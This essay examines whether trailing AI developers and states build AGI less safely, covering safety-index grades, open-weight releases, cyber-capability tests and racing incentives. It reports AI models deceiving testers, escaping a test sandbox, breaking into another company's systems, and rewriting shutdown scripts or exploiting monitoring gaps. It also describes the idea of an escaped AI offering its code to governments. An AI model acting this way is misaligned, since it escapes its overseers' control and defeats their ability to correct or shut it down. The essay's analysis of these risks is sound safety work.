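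A company that skipped safeguards for lack of time is more likely to add them later than one that objects to them on principle. The safeguards in Grok 4.7 are therefore some evidence that xAI had been rushing, at least where weapons and hacking are concerned. But they arrived after Kim's lawsuit and several government investigations, so outside pressure may explain them. Kim also says Musk wanted the testing done, which is evidence against an ideology imposed from the top. He has no obvious reason to flatter Musk while suing his companies.

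xAI's weak testing probably comes from hurry and indifference, and the images probably come from a preference for permissiveness that is partly conviction and partly marketing. The weak testing is more worrying if xAI ever builds AGI, because a company can be relaxed about nudity and still take great care to keep control of its systems. However, xAI has not offered much evidence of such care.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

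The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of whether trailing developers are generally less safe than leaders, which one company's record cannot show. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

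The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the race models. Each expert gave companies letter grades in the areas they knew about. They graded companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

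| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

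The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with the other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored lower. On the same scale, xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, so its F is less decisive than it sounds.

The experts' comments on xAI are harsher than one would expect from that small gap. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI is one of the five companies, out of nine, that have published a safety framework, but its framework doesn't tie decisions about releasing a model to dangerous test results. Hendrycks and Kim could both be right in a situation much like this.

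### Whether grades follow position in the race

At first sight, safety is related to a company's position in the race. The three companies usually counted as leaders have the three highest safety scores, averaging 2.32, while the other six average 0.75. If safety were unrelated to position, the chance of those three having the top three scores would be 1 in 84.

The pattern is much weaker below third place. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese companies with no published safety framework, although it is hard to argue that xAI is further from the frontier than they are. xAI got better grades than either of them for risk assessment and for its safety framework. Its score was pulled down by current harms, where it got an F and they each got a C-, and the experts' criticism in that category was about the images. So xAI ranks below the two Chinese companies more because of one scandal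 than because it takes fewer precautions in general.

Scores also depend heavily on how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts more to credit. xAI answered in earlier editions but not in this one, which may partly explain its fall from fourth place to seventh. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety or just publishes little. A small staff adds to this problem because fewer people are available to write whistleblowing policies and long technical reports. This may help explain Mistral's last place, though its leaders also play down the risks. Staff size is a poor excuse for xAI, which has SpaceX's resources.

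The grades for current harms are a partial check, because they rely heavily on public incidents and on benchmarks that outsiders can run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C there, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba. In information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, while the two Chinese companies got a D. So a good part of the gap between these leaders and these followers comes from what they publish. xAI and Mistral still do badly on current harms, with an F each, and Meta and DeepSeek do only slightly better, with a D-.

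The index also comes from an institute that campaigns on AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and another is how the company responds to proposed safety laws. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators, and some of the experts also campaign on AI. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it was no more likely to build a dangerous system.

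Even if all the scores were accurate, they would not show that falling behind makes a company careless. The leaders have more money for safety teams, and the differences may come from who founded each company. A better test would follow companies over time to see whether their grades drop as they fall behind. Between the winter and summer editions, grades fell for three of the five trailing companies that had earlier grades, and for one of the three leaders. But the institute had also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, both under current harms, where xAI got an F. With only two editions and a change in what was graded, the comparison can't settle whether falling behind makes companies careless.

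### Leaders that retreated and a laggard that improved

The experts found that even the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels, as had Meta. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Russell said companies had once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures and now planned to release them regardless.

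The race models predict this for a leader with a competitor close behind. If the models are right, a company like xAI may do more harm by giving the leaders a reason to be less careful than through anything it builds. The index cannot show which competitors the leaders had in mind, and a company might also say "others might not stop" because it is convenient.

Meta was also behind, but it was the only one of the nine companies whose grade improved, which counts against any theory that trailing companies can only get worse. It rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI and Z.ai slipped. The experts credited it with a fuller safety framework, more testing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. They still criticised it for suppressing dissent among its staff, and its grade was only a D+.

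In September 2026, after the index's evidence had closed, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters' source for the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

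That is better evidence of caution than a published framework, because it set the company back while rivals were releasing models of their own. But OpenAI lost only weeks, since it launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company near the front with another model on the way can accept that delay more easily than one whose next release has to win back its customers. It would be stronger evidence of caution if a trailing company shelved its only competitive model, and nothing in xAI's record so far comes close to that.

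## DeepSeek and Moonshot: followers that publish their models

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot deliberately made its best model worse at hacking before releasing it. Shelving the model would have been a much bigger sacrifice, but Moonshot still gave up some ability for safety while trailing its competitors. It then published the model's weights (its trained parameters), as it and its Hangzhou rival DeepSeek usually do. Publishing weights makes the two companies harder to judge than xAI, because much of what happens next depends on the people who download the model.

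Both companies are close enough to the frontier that they could plausibly build AGI from scratch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a general index of ability, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the earlier Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, some of Moonshot's progress may have come from learning from a competitor's model, and it may find it easier to stay close behind a leader than to overtake one.

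### Why a follower gives its model away

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* uses this example to explain why giving away an expensive model can make practical sense. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, and Moonshot gains users it could not have served itself.

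Those users have good reasons to choose open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says that they are often cheaper, and that businesses like being able to modify them and keep private data on their own systems. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. People who use a marketplace are probably more willing than most to switch to something cheaper, so these models may be less popular elsewhere.

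A free model also limits what rivals can charge for a slightly better one. A follower loses less than a leader by giving its model away, because few customers would have paid a high price for the second-best model. Publishing can also help a company recruit engineers, who can then point to work that outsiders have used and examined. Both motives make sense, but there is less direct evidence for them than for the shortage of computers.

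Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product. Moonshot has hedged against this by attaching a restrictive licence to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

Most of these reasons weaken if the follower catches up. A company with the best model has something to sell and would give up much more by publishing it. So the first company to build an AGI after the leaders may not publish it, even if it published all its earlier models.

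### What publication does to safety

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for abuse, block a user, or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded.

A published model also loses most of its safeguards. The filters that check requests and answers stay on the company's computers, and later users can train away the model's refusals. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models that people have altered in one particular way to stop them refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. The number of models shows little about how many people use them or what for.

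Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a later user to uncover. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that this makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, but that the best current techniques still withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

Each release also gives other builders a starting point. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report, code for running the model efficiently and tools for operating many AI agents at once. The agent tools may matter as much as the weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software that lets a model act on its own.

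K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how far a builder can get from published weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more training. K3's weights had been public since July, so another company with enough chips and good training tasks could have started from them, though few companies have both.

### Government tests of Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the top American models. One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved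 the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders watching the network, though real networks may have them.

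K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so no one had to switch them off. The public cannot switch off the American companies' safeguards, but the institutes had done so to measure what the models could do. The scores therefore do not compare one company's precautions with another's.

K3's weakness at hacking may have had little to do with Moonshot's caution. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, few of those answers would have been about attacks, because Anthropic blocks such requests. In that case, Anthropic's safeguards also limited K3's hacking ability, but only until Moonshot found other training material.

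The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was already shrinking before K3. A UK AISI analysis quoted in Import AI (2026) found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the closed models during that time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability.

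### How Moonshot trimmed K3.1 Pro

While training K3's successor, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Maier says nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that seems too charitable because some of the exercises were about security. Moonshot removed the security material from both the data and the practice tasks, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

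It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test gave each model a program with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models on Moonshot's test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
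| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts took back only a sixth of that. An attacker who can move on to another flaw after a failure would not lose much. (The scores also can't be set beside those from the government tests, because the tasks were different.)

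Moonshot does not seem to have lost much by making the cuts. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, so customers who want a programming agent still get one of the best. Security firms and criminals are the customers most likely to miss the lost ability. Moonshot published the weights within two weeks of the launch, so the cuts did not keep it out of the market for long either.

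AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison understates the risk, because an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account, whereas an attacker with a copy of K3.1 Pro has neither problem. A downloadable model can therefore be more useful to a criminal even if it is worse at hacking.

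K3.1 Pro looks better when compared with other downloadable models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher on Moonshot's test. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro from beating it, so the release mostly gave attackers another model of a kind they already had rather than something new. If DeepSeek's model was the best that attackers could otherwise get, the 9.5-point reduction may have done more good than its size suggests.

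So Moonshot was willing to make its model safer when it had to give up little to do so. We don't know whether it would have kept the weights private if the cuts had failed, or if they had ruined the model's ability to program. Moonshot's principle would be harder to follow if the company could make a model safe enough only by making it uncompetitive.

### DeepSeek's rules for release

DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on 3 December 2026 that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the company compares a new model with other people's models and puts it in one of three tiers. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes them:

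- L1: The model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the relevant safety assessments.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also check it against fixed limits, or "red lines", apply strict precautions, and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
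- L3: The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the assessment shows, and the company records internally, a safe margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

Two of the rules deal with publishing models. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, because downloaders will not have those filters. A model approved for the online service also needs separate approval before its weights are published, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release, according to Cheng (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, whereas xAI released Grok 4 without one.

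DeepSeek's tiers and Moonshot's aim share a weakness, which is that their thresholds depend on other companies' models. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek can publish one nearly as good and stay in L1. When the closed models improve, Moonshot can publish more capable models too. The two companies could keep raising each other's limits without either breaking its own rules.

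A single release that is no more dangerous than the models already in circulation adds little risk, because an attacker would just use one of the others. DeepSeek could defend its releases this way, but the argument is less convincing as a rule for every developer, since the models already in circulation were released on the same reasoning. The red lines set a fixed limit, but L1 models don't have to go through the extra analysis against them. A company eight months behind will rarely have a model in L3, so the strictest rule is unlikely to apply to DeepSeek unless it stops being a follower.

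The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Some of the people who judge a release will therefore have worked on it. The safety margin is in an internal record, so outsiders cannot check it.

The policy is still a real change for DeepSeek, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index six months earlier. But it is only days old, so DeepSeek has had no time to show how it applies the policy. Liu doubts that any AI company will keep voluntary promises that conflict with its commercial interests.

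### The case for publishing

When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that the models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because their safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that the argument that open models help defenders is more than an excuse. Moonshot makes a similar point about organisations with old software that nobody has checked for flaws.

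Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders test it without asking permission. CAISI ran its 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models on its own copies of the weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 before its weights came out, and could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Safety researchers can also alter a published model, which makes it easier to study Casper's question of how well safeguards survive tampering.

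People also disagree about how open weights affect the distribution of power. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counts it as a benefit that open weights bring in less wealthy researchers and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a handful of companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Neither Ball, whose employer sells closed models, nor the companies that publish their models are neutral.

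Stoica also argues that restricting American developers would not keep capable models from malicious people, who can get them elsewhere. This is a reasonable defense of an American company, but not of DeepSeek or Moonshot, because their models are a large part of what people can get elsewhere.

Some benefits of publishing models don't depend on releasing the newest ones. Much research on tampering, for example, could use a model a year old. But investigating a new attack, or giving small companies an alternative to the leaders, requires a model close to the frontier, and those are the most dangerous to publish. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop open-weight models whose safeguards users cannot easily remove, and share the techniques with China. Casper's figures suggest that nobody yet knows how to make such safeguards last.

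All these arguments are also about today's models. If a published model were an AGI that could be turned into a weapon within hours, outside scrutiny would be a weak reason to publish it, because attackers would get the model on the same day as the people examining it.

### Harm by users and a misaligned AI of the company's own

Moonshot's cuts make K3.1 Pro less useful to criminals but do little to prevent misalignment, which matters more to the argument about later builders.

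During cybersecurity tests in Britain, K3 exploited a configuration flaw to leave its test environment and reach the internet, without causing direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin says K3 was looking for the answers to a benchmark. But OpenAI's model had left its test and broken into another company the month before, so this kind of failure is not limited to followers.

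DeepSeek has looked for such behaviour in its own models. It paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess an August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on the results. In one test without DeepSeek's filters, the model tried 40% of the time to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. With the filters, it tried 12% of the time. The filters did not change the model's own tendency to do this, so 40% is the relevant figure for anyone who downloads the weights.

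In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones, but it could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring during long tasks.

DeepSeek's weakness is more likely to be haste or incompetence than disbelief in the risk, since it has found the problem but has not shown that it can fix it. It pays for such tests and lets the tester publish bad results, and its policy distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive people and one that is inclined to.

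If a company published a misaligned AGI and researchers discovered the misalignment afterward, the company could correct its own copy but not anybody else's. But publication might also lead researchers to discover misalignment earlier, while the models are still too weak to do much damage.

An AGI could cause a catastrophe before its release, either during training or while only the company's staff are using it, and then neither effect would matter. Liu reports that OpenAI paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. DeepSeek uses its three tiers to decide whether it may publish a finished model, so they would not require it to pause or postpone training.

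## Governments: the United States, China and states further behind

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training runs under their own rules, and a government could order any company on its territory to do the same. No higher authority can give that order to a government's own project. A state can also classify its mistakes, and its project has no customers to lose. But governments have some reasons to be careful that companies lack, including a duty to protect their population.

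### The two leaders

The US and Chinese governments mostly steer companies instead of building AGI themselves. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. So far the US government has relied on looser tools. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged the leading companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government chooses. Zhou is a Chinese commentator working from other people's reports, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

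Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act as a possible legal route to direct US government control of AGI development. The Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, it might allow the government to reserve the necessary chips for one project and so shut down the others. Whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts is contested.

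In China, the state plans where data centres go and writes technical standards, while companies build the models. The state's motive is fairly clear from *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), which describes faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. Yu heads a state research academy, and the article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

The US and Chinese governments could therefore have an AGI built from scratch, either by taking over companies or by paying them. Both want the economic growth and military strength that AGI would bring, and each has reason to fear the other gaining them.

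### Wealthy followers

A larger group of governments has money but no company at the frontier. The United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models since 2023, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. India approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for a national programme that includes subsidised computing. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model. France has the AI company Mistral, and in 2025 its president announced €109 billion of AI investment, most of it private and some of it from the Emirates.

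States further behind mainly want to avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Zhou describes a €20 billion European fund for large computing centres with that aim, but those centres would still mostly use Nvidia's chips. The Gulf states have the same problem, since the United States controls exports of the best chips, but they have cheap energy, which matters more than it used to. According to Zhou, OpenAI suspended a large project in Britain in April 2026 because industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in America and connecting to the grid could take eight years.

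States further behind have less reason to hurry than the United States and China, because a country that wants independence doesn't have to finish first. They are more likely to build AGI unsafely through incompetence than through haste. A ministry that adapts a downloaded model for its own language and public services may not have anyone who can tell whether the model is misaligned. Such a state would probably get AGI by copying or assembly, and would then depend on what the leaders publish.

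*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Counting all of these projects would overstate the number of contenders, because most had far less computing power than they would need today.

### Russia and North Korea

Russia's state-controlled bank, Sberbank, builds a family of language models called GigaChat, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Sanctions have made it hard for Russia to buy advanced chips.

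North Korea is even shorter of chips, but it has more money than one might think. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would buy about 48,000 Nvidia H100s at the price implied by the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. North Korea would still have to smuggle them in and find the electricity to run them.

Both states would find it easier to steal an AGI than to train one. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may need government help to keep determined states from stealing their models' weights. A state that stole a model would not necessarily get the staff who know its faults, and it could not easily ask the developer for advice.

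Their motive is the survival of the regime, which can encourage either caution or risk-taking. A dictator has good reason to want an obedient AI and to distrust one that might not be. But Rendall and colleagues note that handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. They also quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an escaped AI could send its own code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose. A hostile state could then get the AI by accepting the offer, without having to build or steal anything.

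### Would officials gamble on losing control?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the superpowers carries three dangers: a country may lose it, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of the winner's AI. For the claim that officials would knowingly run the last of these risks, they draw on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The reasoning goes like this:

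1. The first country to build superintelligence might dominate all the others for good.
2. Officials would see domination by a rival as about as bad as a catastrophe, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".
3. It is quicker to build AGI without regard for safety.
4. Officials may therefore come "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".
5. If several powers do this, the combined chance of disaster becomes alarming.

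A rough calculation shows how hostility to a rival affects the risk officials would accept. Suppose they value a safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and loss of control at 0. If they are careful, their project is safe and has a 50% chance of winning. Dropping precautions raises that chance to 60%, which is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control when they win is below about 8%. Officials who thought a rival's victory was as bad as losing control would accept a risk of up to 17%. Being well behind also raises the acceptable risk. If dropping precautions raised their chance of winning from 5% to 15%, officials who valued a rival's victory at 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 33%. A state that could not win even without precautions would gain nothing by dropping them.

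So the argument depends on officials who believe that the prize is decisive, that they are in a race, and that the danger is real. They don't have to be fanatics, at least in a country that is behind but still in contention. The evidence for each of these beliefs is mixed.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. American conduct also seems odd for a country in a race for world domination, since the government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. By November 2026 it had introduced new restrictions on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). But a country that is not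 racing may start if it believes its rival is racing.

Belief in the danger is less evident in Washington. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction from AI. He has also called AI safety concerns a hoax, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. A leader who thinks this puts the risk at about zero, so he is not knowingly accepting a double-digit risk. The result may be just as unsafe, but a frightening accident could change his mind, while it would not sway an official who had already considered the danger and decided to go ahead.

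History has examples of both caution and risk-taking in the face of a rival. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million, even though the country was at war with a rival he believed was building the same weapon. But after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said the odds of war had been between one in three and even. Although Kennedy knew what he was afraid of and could adjust his position from day to day, the crisis still shows that a sane government will run a double-digit risk of disaster to stop a rival gaining an advantage.

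Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could help with safety, because a healthy American lead would leave time to work on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the United States wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The United States would also have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war.

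### Secrecy

Outsiders learned about xAI's failings through a missing system card, an engineer's lawsuit and state investigations. None of these could easily expose a classified project. If a secret model tried to disable its own shutdown, only people with clearance would hear of it, and many of their careers would depend on the project. Researchers in other countries could then make the same mistake.

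Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, which would weaken public debate about its risks. However, secrecy also makes models harder to steal, and every stolen copy creates another builder later. A state project therefore needs to keep its model weights secret while being open about accidents.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a way to do this in an American project. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision would get a formal ruling on their objection, and could stay anonymous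 by having a colleague argue the case for them.

Either the engineers or the leadership could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, given legal powers by Congress, could block the training of a new model, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The plan also calls for a group to prepare for diplomacy with rivals, technology to check that other countries keep to an agreement, and limits on how much research the AI does on its own.

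Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the plan covers training and internal use as well as release. But the board is bound by the same classification rules as everyone else. It can refuse a dangerous training run, but if the president ignored the refusal, the public might never find out. The plan also assumes a legislature that can give a board independent powers, which most of the states that people worry about don't have.

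### What only states can do

Governments can pay for safety work that brings in no revenue. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 although neither sells a model. Governments can also help their enemies be careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to fire a nuclear weapon without authorization. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a government that solved part of the alignment problem would have good reason to give the solution away.

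Only states can make binding agreements with one another, and the United States and China have begun to. They made two agreements on AI in late 2026, neither of which limits what anyone may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

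A state can also use force. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers already deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence, because each could sabotage the others' projects with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a major power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The threat would be more credible against a late builder without nuclear weapons, but it might also lead that builder to hide its project.

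### What Beijing says about losing control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in it that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI may develop goals that humans did not expect, which might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

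The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about slow negotiations, poor countries' lack of access, and foreign export controls. Qing Yuan does say that AI must always stay under human control, but also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. As jacquesthibs points out, the essay does not call for slowing down. It proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and it does not list loss of control among them.

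Other official publications differ. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, accepts that loss of control is a real risk, blames America's market-led approach, and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. But in a dialogue in People's Daily (2026), the AI scientist Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush into irreversible danger. So the Party's press lets people worry about superintelligence, and even recommend a slower pace, without committing the government to one.

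In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes the standards as running from development to deployment, but found no timetable or finished rules. Standards that covered development could apply to a model before its release.

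China will very probably write these standards, because it writes many, but what they will require is much less certain. It had nearly 200 key AI standards by August, according to Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of those 78 standards are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. A country can be very good at writing sector standards without knowing how to write one for a system that might deceive its testers.

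Official statements are an even poorer guide to future policy in Washington. In September, the president dismissed fears of extinction, then agreed to a channel for AI incidents. He rejected global AI regulation in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and a day later said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails".

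Chinese companies can at least learn from official language what the state expects of them. DeepSeek published its release policy, which covers loss of control, a month after the announcement and 17 days after the essay. The timing may be a coincidence, and DeepSeek had commissioned safety tests before then. Officials would provide better evidence by making a decision that required a sacrifice, such as stopping a leading Chinese company's training run because the model had failed a test.

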